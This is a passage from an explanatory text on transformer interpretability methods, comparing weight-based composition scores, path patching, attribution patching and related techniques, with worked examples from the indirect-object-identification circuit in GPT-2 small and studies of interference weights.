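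Signals can also cancel. Suppose A adds an amount a to B's input directly, and also drives an intermediate head that adds −a. B's input then doesn't depend on A, so their correlation is zero and deleting A has no effect on B, but cutting only the direct edge would change B's input on every prompt where a isn't zero. Finding this connection requires an intervention on a single edge, such as path patching.

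### Heads that represent a task and heads that drive the answer

In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) compared the similarity of single attention heads' recorded outputs with the heads' causal effects. They gave four Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models examples of seven relations, such as antonyms, in three formats: English, another language, and multiple choice. They used representational similarity analysis to find heads that represent the relation itself, comparing each head's outputs for every pair of 1,050 prompts and checking whether prompts with the same relation gave more similar outputs, whatever their format. To find heads that affect the answer, they took each head's average output on intact prompts, inserted it while the model processed prompts with scrambled examples, and measured how much more likely the correct answer became.

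The two rankings shared none of their top five heads in any of the four models, and at most four of their top 20. Among the top 100, they shared from 6 heads in Llama 3.1 70B to 39 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

Part of this gap exists because the similarity score is higher for heads that ignore format, while a head can help produce an answer precisely because it encodes the format. The similarity heads also have some causal power. When Opiełka and colleagues added those heads' combined output to the stream of Llama 3.1 70B, the model became more likely to give "sweet" as the opposite of "salty", even when the output came from multiple-choice prompts. The causal heads' output on the same prompts mostly made an opening bracket more likely. The study concerns heads and not edges, so it can't show how often two correlated heads lack a causal link. But it is strong evidence against using representational similarity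 to pick out the heads with the largest effect on an answer.

### Splitting an attention score by source

Calculating direct contributions takes only one prompt. The score that position i gives to position j is xᵢᵀ QK xⱼ, where xⱼ is the sum of everything that earlier components have written at position j. Write oₖⱼ for the part that component k wrote. Then

xᵢᵀ QK xⱼ = Σₖ xᵢᵀ QK oₖⱼ

with one term for each earlier head, each earlier MLP and the token embedding. This equation splits the key side. Splitting xᵢ instead gives each component's contribution through the query. To handle layer normalisation, one can divide every term by the standard deviation recorded on that prompt, and the terms then still add up to the actual score.

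The matrix is the same one used in the K-composition score, but here it acts on the vector the earlier head actually wrote. In the earlier example of a head with a strong and a weak channel, the head reading the weak channel scored 0.0995 regardless of how much signal that channel carried, whereas here a strong signal in that channel produces a large term. The terms also have signs, so a head that reduces attention to a position gets a negative term. Each term applies only to one prompt and one pair of positions, while a weight score applies to the whole model.

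A large term may still have no effect on attention, because softmax depends only on the differences between the scores at each position. Suppose a name mover at the end of an IOI prompt attends only to "Mary" and "John". One earlier head adds 5 to both scores, and an S-inhibition head subtracts 2 from the score for "John" only. "Mary" then receives 88% of the attention. Removing the head that adds 5 leaves this unchanged, but removing the S-inhibition head lowers it to 50%. Chen, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Every Component is a Lookup*, therefore score a component by the standard deviation of its terms over positions, which is 0 for the head that adds 5 and 1 for the S-inhibition head.

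### Three methods that use such sums

In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) split the query side and the key side at once, by feature instead of by head. A feature is a direction in the stream that tends to be active for one recognisable kind of content. The researchers, at the AI company Anthropic, train a separate network called a sparse autoencoder to find these directions. Their QK attributions write the score as a sum over pairs of one query feature and one key feature, plus terms for biases and for what the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. The researchers also calculate how much of the link between two features each head carries, by passing the source feature through the head's OV matrix and multiplying by the recorded attention.

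Kamath and colleagues applied this attribution method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow. Pairing "yellow" in the query with "banana" in the key raised the attention score in one group of heads and lowered it in another. With "red" instead of "yellow", these effects reversed. When the team replaced "yellow" with "red" in the queries of these heads, the answer changed to "No". The attributions suggested where to intervene, but the evidence that the heads matter comes from the intervention. The summed attributions also explain the score at only one position, so the team had to investigate by hand why other positions received less attention.

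*Information Flow Routes* (2024), by Javier Ferrando and Elena Voita, splits the vectors that heads move, rather than the attention scores. A head's output is a sum over the positions it attends to, and each position's vector is a sum over earlier components, so the method can work backwards from the prediction and assign each component a share. Chen and colleagues point out that it follows only the value pathway and ignores signs, so a head that suppresses a word looks the same as one that promotes it. Leaving out the query pathway is a serious omission for the IOI circuit, because the S-inhibition heads reach the name movers through their queries.

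The method that Chen and colleagues propose, UNPACK, keeps the signs and follows queries, keys and values. It starts from the predicted token or from a chosen head, divides the credit among the components that fed each input, and repeats this until it reaches the token embeddings. They checked on 100 IOI prompts whether it finds the connections that Wang and colleagues had reported:

| Connection | Input | Found | Median rank when found |
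|---|---|---|---|
| S-inhibition to name mover | Queries | 100% | 1 |
| Duplicate-token to S-inhibition | Values | 95% | 1 |
| Induction to S-inhibition | Values | 96% | 2 |
| Previous-token to induction | Keys | 98% | 3 |

"Found" means that a head of the expected class was among the 100 upstream components with the most credit, in a ranking that excludes heads in layer 0. The agreement is impressive for a method that never intervenes, but for each connection Chen and colleagues looked only at the input that Wang and colleagues had already identified, which made the search easier. When all three inputs are pooled, the top S-inhibition head drops from first to fourth among the sources for the name movers. Chen and colleagues say that MLPs and early heads accumulate credit simply because so many paths run through them.

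UNPACK also identifies duplicate-token heads as sources for the induction heads' queries. It found at least one every time it started from an induction head, and the highest-ranked one had a median rank of 1. These heads may be part of the circuit that the earlier work didn't describe, or their contribution may be large but have little effect. Chen and colleagues leave the question for future work.

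They compared their scores with interventions in five Pythia models, removing a component's output from the input to all later attention layers and measuring the rise in perplexity. Among components in the same layer, the rank correlation between this rise and the component's total attention score averaged between 0.72 and 0.86, depending on the model. This is good evidence for the total scores, but each test cut all of a component's connections to later attention at once, so the score for a single edge could still be badly wrong.

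### From a contribution to an effect

A head's share of an attention score can differ greatly from its effect on the attention. Suppose two earlier heads each add 5 to the score of one position, and the only other position has a score of 0. The first position gets 99.995% of the attention. Each head contributes half of its score, but removing either one only lowers the attention to 99.3%, while removing both lowers it to 50%.

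In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) address this by recalculating the softmax. Their method, ACC++, splits a score by earlier component and by singular direction of the QK matrix. It then removes the highest-ranked contributions one at a time, recalculating attention after each removal, until attention to the chosen position falls below a threshold. The removed signals are jointly necessary to keep attention at or above that threshold, provided the rest of the head's input stays the same. In GPT-2 small, the average IOI trace has 85 components and 154 edges, compared with 205 and 639 for an earlier version of the method. Franco and colleagues also find that the traces depend heavily on the order of the two names, which averaging over prompts could easily hide.

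This is a causal claim about where a head attends, and it doesn't establish that the head affects the model's answer. The head may attend to a position and copy something that no later component uses or that another head also supplies. Franco and colleagues tested the effect on the answer separately by deleting selected signals from the model, and found that the deletions often, but not always, measurably affected IOI performance.

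Later heads can also compensate for a change to an earlier one. To stop Claude 3.5 Haiku from repeating a name it had seen earlier in the prompt, Kamath and colleagues had to alter between 3% and 10% of its heads. When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, they needed to alter fewer than half as many. They suspect that when one head stops attending to the name, a later head starts attending to it instead. A recording of the unaltered model can't show this response, because it occurs only after someone alters the earlier head.

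## Path patching: testing whether a connection affects the output

Researchers can test a connection by changing a signal inside the model and running the model again. In activation patching, they replace a component's output with the output it had on a counterfactual prompt and measure how much the model's answer changes. Path patching replaces only the signal along a single edge, so it measures effective connectivity between two particular components.

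### From a whole head to a single edge

When a researcher replaces the whole output of head 8.10 on an IOI sentence, every later component that reads the residual stream receives the altered signal, including the name movers, the other heads in layers 9 to 11, several MLPs and the final logits. If the answer changes, 8.10 matters on this task, but the effect could have come through any of these components.

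*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes two arrangements of components that look identical when component A's output is removed. In the first, A affects C only through B. In the second, A affects C directly, and B also reads A's signal and boosts it. Suppose A writes 1. In the first arrangement, B doubles this and passes 2 to C. In the second, C gets 1 from A and another 1 from B. Removing A's output takes C's input from 2 to 0 in both. Cutting only the edge from A to C leaves C's input at 2 in the first arrangement but reduces it to 1 in the second.

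Wang and colleagues designed path patching to separate such cases. For the edge from head 8.10 to the query of head 9.9, it works like this:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and on a counterfactual prompt, and save every head's output from both runs.
2. Run the original prompt again with 8.10's output replaced by its counterfactual value. Hold all the other heads at their original outputs, but let the MLPs and layer normalisation recompute.
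3. During this run, compute the query that 9.9 would form from the altered stream, and save it.
4. Run the original prompt once more and insert the saved query into 9.9. Let everything after it recompute as usual.
5. Subtract the logit of "John" from the logit of "Mary" to get the logit difference, and compare it with the unaltered model's. Average the change over many pairs of prompts (Wang and colleagues used more than 200).

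Saving and inserting a key or a value instead of a query tests the other two kinds of edge. Using the final state of the residual stream as the receiver tests a head's direct effect on the output.

An edge gets a high score only if the altered query changes what head 9.9 does and that change affects the answer. If backup heads compensate for the change in step 4, the score can be low even though the signal strongly affected head 9.9.

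### What counts as a direct path

Holding the other heads fixed in step 2 blocks every route through another head but leaves routes through MLPs open, so a "direct" edge can include an MLP. For example, the sender might write 4 on the original prompt and 0 on the counterfactual, while an MLP between the two heads subtracts half of what it reads. If the MLP recomputes, the receiver's input falls from 2 to 0. If the MLP is held at its original output of −2, the input falls from 2 to −2, twice the change. Only the second change isolates the route that the composition score measures.

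Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, leave this decision to the researcher. They extend the method from single edges to any set of paths from the input to the output. A model with two layers, f₀ and f₁, that each add to the stream computes

G(x) = f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x

The input x appears four times, once for each path. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give each appearance its own copy of the input:

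G(x₀, x₁, x₂, x₃) = f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

To test whether f₁ uses f₀'s output, the researcher sets x₃ to the counterfactual prompt and the other three inputs to the original. The model recomputes each copy of a layer from whichever prompt feeds it, so nothing stays frozen. The researcher can patch a route through an MLP or leave it alone, as with any other path.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues patch every path that should be unimportant under a hypothesis and check whether the output stays the same, whereas Wang and colleagues patch an edge that may be important and look for a large change. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give a hypothesis a score of 100% if the model's loss stays the same on every example. In their study of induction heads, a hypothesis scores 0% if the loss changes as much as it does when they patch every path through those heads.

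Their model had two layers of attention and no MLPs, much like the one in which Elhage and colleagues found the previous-token link from the weights. On the standard account, the induction heads' keys depend only on the previous-token head, and their queries and values depend only on the token embeddings. This hypothesis explained 28.2% of the effect. Adding paths through first-layer heads that attend to their own position raised the figure to 48.6%, and allowing matches on up to three recent tokens instead of one raised it to 55.2%. Including a second behavior of one induction head, copying earlier tokens that are generally likely to recur, raised it to 73.5%. So the link found in the weights is only part of what these heads use on ordinary text, and more than a quarter of the effect remained unexplained.

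### Tracing the IOI circuit back from the output

Wang and colleagues began at the logits and worked back towards the input. The counterfactual prompt in every path-patching step was the same sentence with three unrelated names.

The researchers first patched each head's direct path to the logits at the last token. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (the name movers) greatly reduced the logit difference, while patching 10.7 and 11.10 (the negative name movers) raised it. On average, the name movers put 0.59 of their attention on the correct name, and the more they attended to a name, the more they raised its logit (correlation above 0.81). The weights supported this too. When the researchers multiplied the residual stream at a name by a name mover's OV matrix and converted the result to logits, that name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for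 an average head.

Wang and colleagues next looked for what determines where the name movers attend. They tested only the queries, reasoning that the values mostly copy names and that the keys at "Mary" can't contain much about the task because "Mary" comes so early in the sentence. This reasoning is plausible, but they did not test it. The paths from the four S-inhibition heads had a significant effect, and patching all four at once made the name movers attend more to the first "John" and less to "Mary".

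The signal from these heads has two parts, the identity of the repeated name and its position. To separate them, the team replaced the four heads' whole outputs with outputs from sentences that changed one part or both. The logit difference was 3.55 before any replacement. It fell to 2.45 with a random name but the correct position. It fell to −0.99 with the correct name but a signal pointing to the other position, so the model now preferred "John". Inverting both parts gave −3.16, almost as large as the original difference but in the opposite direction.

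The S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John", so the position of the first "John" has to reach them through other heads. Path patching into the S-inhibition heads' values identified duplicate-token heads 0.1 and 3.0 and induction heads 5.5 and 6.9. Heads 0.1 and 3.0 also act through the S-inhibition heads' keys, but with the opposite effect on the answer. Patching either head as a whole would have mixed the two effects. The last step patched paths into the induction heads' keys at the token after the first "John" and identified previous-token heads 2.2 and 4.11 as the main senders.

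When the resulting circuit runs alone, with all the other heads replaced by their average outputs, the logit difference is 3.10, or 87% of the full model's 3.56. Papers often quote this 87% as the circuit's faithfulness. The figure depends on MLPs that the circuit diagram leaves out, because Wang and colleagues left every MLP running. When they knocked out all the MLPs after the first layer, the logit difference fell to −1.1.

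They also removed whole classes of heads from the circuit:

| Heads removed | Logit difference left |
|---|---|
| None | 2.62 |
| Name movers (9.6, 9.9, 10.0) | 2.11 |
| Previous-token heads (2.2, 4.11) | 1.31 |
| Induction heads (5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9) | 0.97 |
| Duplicate-token heads (0.1, 0.10, 3.0) | 0.60 |
| S-inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10) | 0.24 |
| Negative name movers (10.7, 11.10) | 4.07 |

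These values are best compared with each other, since the 2.62 for the intact circuit doesn't match the 3.10 used to calculate the faithfulness figure. Removing the name movers has surprisingly little effect because the circuit includes their backups. Without the S-inhibition heads, the behaviour almost disappears.

### The counterfactual prompt decides which edges appear

Patching an edge can have an effect only if the sender's output differs between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda list several ways to alter the names in the IOI sentence, and each exposes different parts of the circuit. In the original, the names come in the order John, Mary, John. The last column of the table below follows from the architecture:

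| Names in the counterfactual | What differs from the original | Can the edge from 4.11 to the induction heads' keys show an effect? |
|---|---|---|
| John, Mary, Mary | Which name is the answer, and its position | No |
| Mary, John, Mary | Which name is the answer, but not its position | Yes |
| John, Mary, Alice | Whether any name repeats | No |
| Alice, Bob, Charlie | Every name, and whether any repeats | Yes |

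Head 4.11 acts at the token after the first name. Information in these models moves only forward through the text, so changing the third name can't alter anything at that token. In the rows marked "No", the counterfactual value of the signal is therefore identical to the original, and patching the edge has exactly zero effect. With three unrelated names, the same edge is one of the two main routes into the induction heads' keys.

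A counterfactual can also show what information a connection carries. Wang and colleagues patched the duplicate-token and induction heads together, using outputs from sentences in which the repeated name had a different position. This reduced the logit difference by at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. When they changed only the name and kept its position, the reduction was less than 8% as large. These heads evidently pass on where the name occurred and very little about which name it was. Someone who tried only the second counterfactual could have concluded that the heads hardly matter.

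Patching never detects components that do the same thing on both prompts. Patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" finds components that distinguish the two people, but misses those that establish the answer should be a country. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend narrow prompt changes for exploring a circuit and a wide range of changes for confirming one.

### Noise, zeros and averages

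Some researchers corrupt the activations directly instead of writing a second prompt. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues compared the two approaches on the prompt "The organization estimates that [N]-", where N is a number and GPT-2 small usually continues with another number. They altered the input to one head at a time. When they added random noise to the number's embedding, the probability of a numerical continuation fell from 88.1% to 82.5% for head 5.6 and to 83.9% for head 6.1. When they used a different number as the counterfactual, the probabilities were 88.0% and 88.3%. The two heads probably help to recognise that the token is a number, which is information that noise destroys but a different number preserves.

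Setting a head's output to zero, called zero ablation, is simpler still, but zero has no special meaning inside the model. Later components may rely on the head's average output as a constant, and Wang and colleagues found the results noisy. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, suggests zero ablation only when no contrasting pair of prompts is available.

Mean ablation replaces the output with its average over a set of prompts, which removes whatever varies across the set and keeps whatever is constant. An average over IOI sentences would still include the information that a name repeats, so Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three different names. They also calculated a separate average for each sentence template to keep the information about grammar.

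In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) measured how much such choices matter. They altered the second "John" in 500 IOI prompts, restored one head's original output at a time, and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean. When they replaced the name with "Mary" and measured logit difference, they detected one of the three name movers and three of the four S-inhibition heads. When they added noise and measured the probability of the correct name, they detected no name movers and two S-inhibition heads. Neither version came close to recovering the circuit, which they take as a sign that finding all of it required path patching and extensive manual inspection.

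### Breaking the behaviour or restoring it

Wang and colleagues used noising, which inserts counterfactual activations into a run on the original prompt. Zhang and Nanda used denoising, which inserts original activations into a run on the corrupted prompt. Noising tests which signals are necessary for the behaviour, and denoising tests which are sufficient to restore it.

Noising and denoising can give different results when component C receives input from both A and B. If C needs both inputs, noising either one breaks C, but denoising only one restores nothing. If either input is enough, denoising either one restores C, while noising one has no effect because the other still supplies the signal. Testing one edge at a time can therefore miss redundant connections when noising and connections that only work together when denoising.

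Restoring a set of edges can recover the model's answer even if the set omits part of the circuit. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron there combines the two words. The circuit has three edges: "Nobel" to the head, the head to the neuron, and "Peace" to the neuron. Restoring the first and third is enough, because the head then outputs the correct signal to the neuron. A search that stopped once the answer returned would never test the edge between the head and the neuron. If every edge outside the circuit is noised instead, the model still answers "Prize" only if all three edges keep their original values.

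### How to measure the change

Most IOI studies use the logit difference between the two names. A head that raises both logits equally, for example by making names in general more likely, doesn't change it. Probability is less suitable for finding harmful heads, because the correct name already has a low probability on a corrupted prompt and can't fall much further. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the second "John" with "Mary", they detected both negative name movers using logit difference but only one using probability. KL divergence measures the change in the whole next-token distribution, so it also detects changes unrelated to the two names.

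Averaging positive and negative changes across prompts can hide an edge's effect. If patching an edge raises the logit difference by 2 on half the prompts and lowers it by 2 on the other half, the average change is zero. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues avoid this by measuring the size of the change on each prompt before averaging. They point out that the 87% faithfulness figure for the IOI circuit compares two averages, so errors on individual prompts may have cancelled.

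The cancellation is sometimes useful. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda found that a constant in GPT-2 small raises the logit of "John" by about 1 relative to "Mary", roughly a third of the logit difference in his example. This effect is unrelated to finding the indirect object, and averaging over pairs of prompts that swap the two names cancels it.

### The cost of testing every edge

Step 2 of path patching needs only one run per sender, because with the other heads frozen, that run produces the altered inputs for every receiver. Step 4 needs a separate run for each edge, and GPT-2 small has 28,512 edges between heads. Testing them all on 200 pairs of prompts would take about 5.7 million runs, and distinguishing token positions would multiply that number.

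Wang and colleagues needed far fewer because they patched into a whole class of receivers at once and followed only the strongest results. This saves time, but it can miss an edge into a single name mover if the other name movers dominate the result. Someone also has to choose sensible receivers at each step, which becomes harder in larger models.

### Estimating all the edges with gradients

Nanda proposed attribution patching as a cheap approximation. Instead of making each change and rerunning the model, one uses the gradient, which gives the effect of a very small change, and assumes that the effect grows in proportion. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied this to edges and called it edge attribution patching. The estimated effect of an edge is

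(s′ − s)ᵀ ∂L/∂r

where s and s′ are the sender's outputs on the original and counterfactual prompts, L is the metric, and ∂L/∂r is its gradient with respect to the part of the receiver's input that the edge feeds. By the chain rule, this gradient combines the receiver's read weights with the sensitivity of the answer to what the receiver does. The score therefore depends on the weights, the recorded activations and the task. Syed and colleagues also treat MLPs as components in their own right, so their edge between two heads excludes the routes through MLPs that Wang and colleagues include.

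Two forward passes give every s and s′, and one backward pass gives every gradient. Each edge then requires only a dot product. Nanda estimates that this is about 30,000 times faster than real patching when applied to every head at every position of a 100-token prompt in the 48-layer GPT-2 XL.

Syed and colleagues compared the estimates with real patching in a small model that completes Python docstrings. The fit was weak, with an R² of 0.27, and the estimates were on average about twice the real effects. Even so, on two of three tasks, the method matched the circuits researchers had found by hand better than did ACDC, an automated method that actually patches edges and prunes those with little effect. The method seems much better at separating important edges from unimportant ones than at measuring the size of their effects. The hand-made circuits are imperfect, as Syed and colleagues acknowledge,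 so agreement with them doesn't prove that an edge matters.

Gradient-based approximations of patching work with fewer metrics than real patching does. For example, KL divergence from the unaltered model is at its minimum of zero before any change, so its gradient there is zero and every edge scores zero.

### Why saturated attention misleads gradients

A head that already gives one position nearly all its attention barely responds to a small change in its query, but a large change can redirect that attention completely. In the earlier case of two positions whose scores differ by 10, the first gets 99.995% of the attention. If the counterfactual query makes the scores equal, this falls to 50%. The gradient at the starting point is 0.000045 per unit of score difference, so the linear estimate for the 10-unit change is a fall of 0.045 percentage points, which is about 1,100 times too small.

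Starting from equal scores, the gradient is 0.25, so the estimated effect of a 10-point change in score is 250 percentage points, when the largest possible effect is 50. The same pair of prompts can give a severe underestimate or an overestimate, depending on which prompt supplies the gradient. The most important edges in the IOI circuit are subject to this error because the S-inhibition heads act on the name movers through their queries.

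*AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) corrects for this by recalculating the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the steps that follow. In the example, the corrected estimate would include the full fall to 50%. Correcting all the queries and keys in a model together takes less computation than two additional forward passes.

They also address a second error, which arises when a component's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. If the direct effect is 10 and the indirect effect is −9, the total is 1. Overestimating the indirect effect by just 10% reduces the total to 0.1, making the component appear ten times less important than it is. To reduce this error, they block the gradient through one layer at a time, so that at least some of the estimates avoid the cancellation, and then average the estimates' absolute values. This requires one backward pass per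 layer.

Kramár and colleagues tested single components rather than edges, in models with up to 12 billion parameters. Plain attribution patching found the most important components with less compute than the other approximations they tried, and the two corrections reduced the number it missed. In the largest model, most of the gain for attention came from recalculating the attention weights. They use the estimates only to decide the order in which to actually patch components. This removes false positives with little compute, but an important component with a very low estimate may never be patched.

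Another variant measures the gradient at several points between the original and the counterfactual. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of the field, reports that this makes the discovered circuits more faithful. In the example of the two positions, averaging the gradient over the whole 10-point interval would give the exact answer, but each additional measurement requires another pass through the model.

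### Keeping token positions apart

Wang and colleagues patched most edges at a specific token, such as the second "John". Automated methods usually add up an edge's scores over the whole prompt, so an edge that scores 100 at one token and −100 at another totals zero and drops out of the circuit. An edge with a small effect at many tokens can also outrank one with a large effect at a single token.

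Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, measured both problems on the IOI task in GPT-2 small. They ranked the edges once by the sum of their signed scores over positions and once by the sum of the absolute values. The top 1% of edges differed by 17.1% between the two rankings, compared with 3.9% between rankings made in the same way from different subsets of the data. Ranking edges by their largest score at any position instead of the total changed 17.5% of the top 1%, compared with 3.6% between data subsets.

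Their method scores every edge separately at each position. It also adds edges that run between positions inside a head, one each for the query, key and value. For these, it recalculates the head's output exactly after the change and uses the gradient only for the steps after that, much as Kramár and colleagues do. Edges from an earlier head to a later head's query at the same position still rely on the ordinary gradient, which passes through the softmax, so saturated attention can distort their scores.

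Haklay and colleagues first tried the method on a task in which GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a later year. Their circuits were about as faithful as those from ordinary edge attribution patching, but had orders of magnitude fewer edges. Some of that reduction comes from leaving out copies of the same edge, because a circuit that ignores position has to include each edge at every token, even where the edge has no effect.

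The prompts in that task all have the same length, so the fifth token always has the same role. For prompts of different lengths, Haklay and colleagues label spans of text by role. "War" in one prompt and "Black Plague" in another both count as the subject, and the method adds up the scores within each role. Across three tasks and two models, circuits built this way were more faithful for their size than circuits that ignore position. Labels from a language model worked about as well as human-written labels.

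## Why weight scores and causal effects disagree

The composition score and path patching can rank the same edges in opposite orders without either being wrong. Path patching measures the combined result of all the steps from the sender's input to the model's answer, while the composition score describes only one of those steps. Explaining a disagreement means finding the step that amplified a weakly aligned signal or blocked a strongly aligned one. Patching can also miss a connection that the model normally uses, because the model can often work without it.

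### The factors in an edge's effect

On any one prompt, the effect of an edge depends on:

- how well the sender's write directions line up with the receiver's read directions
- how strong a signal the sender's input contains for the channel they share
- how much attention the sender pays to the position that holds this signal
- how far the signal shifts the receiver's attention, given what else is competing in the softmax
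- whether later layers use the change in the receiver's output

The composition score covers only the alignment of the weights. (A signal that enters through the values doesn't shift the receiver's attention, but the receiver still has to attend to the position where the sender wrote it.)

The input alone can reverse the ranking of two edges. The head in the earlier example writes with gain 10 along e₁ and gain 1 along e₂, so a later head that reads only e₁ scores 0.995 and one that reads only e₂ scores 0.0995. Suppose that on some task the head writes 8 along e₂ and nothing along e₁. The e₂ reader then receives 8 and the e₁ reader receives 0, despite its higher score. If the head writes nothing along either direction on the counterfactual prompt, patching the edge to the e₂ reader removes the whole signal, while patching the edge to the e₁ reader changes nothing.

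To write the full 8, the sender must also attend fully to the position holding the signal. If it gives that position only a quarter of its attention, and the other positions contain no such signal, it writes 2. Suppose this adds 2 to the receiver's attention score for some position. If the receiver was splitting its attention evenly between that position and one other, its attention to that position rises from 50% to 88%. If the softmax was already saturated in favour of the other position, adding 2 barely changes the receiver's attention.

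Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, derive an exact formula for the next step. Suppose an edge adds s to the attention score of one position. Removing s multiplies that position's term in the softmax by e⁻ˢ. The sum of all the terms therefore shrinks by a factor r = 1 − A(1 − e⁻ˢ), where A is the attention the position had before the removal. The head's output changes by

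−((1 − r) / r) · (v − v̄)

where v is what the head would output if it attended only to that position, and v̄ is what it outputs before the removal. If A is close to 0, then r is close to 1 and almost nothing changes. Nothing changes either if v equals v̄, for example because all the positions the head attends to hold the same information. In the evenly split case, taking away the 2 moves the head's output by 38% of the difference between the two positions' values.

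Even then, the answer changes only if later components use the new output. The factors roughly multiply, so if any is near zero, the edge has almost no effect, however high its composition score.

### Alignment is common after training

High composition scores between heads are common, so a high score isn't notable by itself. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, Wang (2026; not the Wang who led the IOI study) computed the score for every eligible pair of components in seven models and compared it with the score that randomly rotated weights would give. In GPT-2 small, 47% of the head-to-head scores were at least two standard deviations above this baseline, averaged over the three types of composition. In models with random initial weights, only 2–3% were.

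Training therefore aligns heads far more often than any one task could need, given that the IOI circuit has 26 heads. So Wang used a stricter standard to pick out individual edges, comparing each one with edges of the same type that span the same number of layers. This left 1,051 of the 28,512 possible edges between heads. Wang describes even these as potential connectivity, meaning channels that the weights permit but the model may not use on a given input.

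The map agrees with causal evidence in some places. It ranks previous-token head 4.11 as the strongest K-composition sender to each of the five induction heads in GPT-2 small, without any information about behaviour. In path patching on IOI prompts, the same head was one of the two main senders to the induction heads' keys. The map also agrees somewhat with functional connectivity, but only between neurons. Neuron pairs whose write and read directions have an absolute cosine of at least 0.5 had a median absolute correlation of 0.31 on ordinary text, compared with 0.03 for random pairs.

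Wang also measures a term that the composition scores leave out, which arises when a sender writes into a receiver's queries and keys at once. With the same kind of normalisation, this term's score can't exceed the smaller of the Q- and K-composition scores. In GPT-2 small, it never exceeded 35% of that smaller score.

### A direct comparison in a two-layer model

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, compared weight scores with interventions in a model small enough to test every pair of heads. It has two layers of eight attention heads, no MLPs and a residual stream 64 numbers wide. They trained it on images from Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters. Each sequence shows two characters, each followed by a label, then repeats one of the characters, and the model has to give that character's label. Labels are assigned at random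 in every sequence, so the model can't memorise them. It reaches 99.99% accuracy by forming induction heads in the second layer.

Singh and colleagues tested what the first layer sends to the second by setting the outputs of selected first-layer heads to zero while keeping part of the second layer as it was in an unaltered run. When they fixed the second layer's attention patterns, the removal could act only through that layer's value vectors, and when they fixed the value vectors, it could act only through the attention patterns.

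| First-layer heads removed | Accuracy with attention held fixed | Accuracy with values held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 5 | 99.85% | 69.87% |
| 0, 3, 4, 6 and 7 | 34.27% | 99.32% |

Heads 1, 2 and 5 are previous-token heads and influence where the second layer attends, while the other five mainly influence what it copies. With attention held fixed, accuracy is 55% after removing all eight heads, but 34.27% after removing only those five. The previous-token heads probably send unhelpful content through the values when the other heads are missing. Singh and colleagues see signs of such interference elsewhere in the model.

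They then kept one head active in each layer and measured how well each pair solved the task. With values held fixed, the path from head 2 in the first layer to head 3 in the second reached 90%. They list six active paths, from three previous-token heads to three induction heads.

The composition score was also high for the main links, which run from first-layer head 2 to the keys of second-layer heads 1 and 3, and from first-layer head 6 to the values of second-layer head 3. But many other pairs scored above average, and Singh and colleagues describe the weight-based map as "way noisier" than the one from interventions.

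That judgement comes from comparing the two maps by eye, since they don't report a correlation between them. Some of the noise may come from accidental overlap, which is larger in a 64-dimensional stream. Unrelated heads there score about 0.125 on average, compared with the 0.036 expected in GPT-2 small. They also used a simpler version of the score, which compares the sender's output matrix with the receiver's key or value matrix and leaves out the other two matrices in the full product. Still, this is the most direct comparison between the two methods, and it suggests that the score is good for finding candidates but poor at ruling them out.

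### Interference weights

Some strong virtual weights do nothing useful on any text. Because many components share the residual stream, strengthening one useful link also changes other links that overlap with it. An interference weight is a virtual weight that arises this way and is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour.

Turner and colleagues at Anthropic looked for such weights in a transformer with one layer, four attention heads and 2.9 million parameters. The model has no layer normalisation, so every path through the stream is a fixed product of matrices. They replaced the MLP's neurons with 4,096 more interpretable features and wrote out every virtual weight between tokens, positions, features and output logits. There were about 331 million of these weights, more than 100 times the original model's parameter count.

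They measured two properties of each weight. Effectiveness is the size of its effect on the model's predictions, which they estimated over about 537 million tokens. For a weight w that acts directly on the logit of one token, it is

½ w² · E[s² p(1 − p)]

where s is the activity of the weight's source, p is the probability that the model gives to the target token, and E is the average over the text. Suppose the source has activity 1. A weight of 3 to a token with probability 0.0001 has an effectiveness of 0.00045, while a weight of 1 to a token with probability 0.3 has an effectiveness of 0.105. The smaller weight is over 200 times more effective, because its target is a token the model might plausibly predict.

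A weight's helpfulness is how much removing it increases prediction error on average. Helpfulness is negative for a weight that makes predictions worse. A weight has to be effective to be very helpful or very harmful, but its effectiveness doesn't determine which.

For example, the model reads "ACETYLCHOLINE" in pieces and completes it by predicting "E" after "IN". However, the largest direct weight from "IN" to any output token supports "utions". That token never follows "IN" in the training text, so whenever this weight changes the prediction, the prediction gets worse. The weight does little damage because other paths outweigh it. It is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN". Ranking the weights from "IN" by effectiveness instead of size puts "T" first and "E" second, both plausible continuations in capital letters.

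This case is persuasive because tokens and logits need no interpretation, so a badly chosen feature can't explain the odd weight. But large weights aren't always misleading. The largest weights for a feature that responds to Chinese text support a Chinese full stop and the first bytes of Chinese characters, and these weights are quite helpful. Across the model, Turner and colleagues found both helpful and harmful weights at every magnitude.

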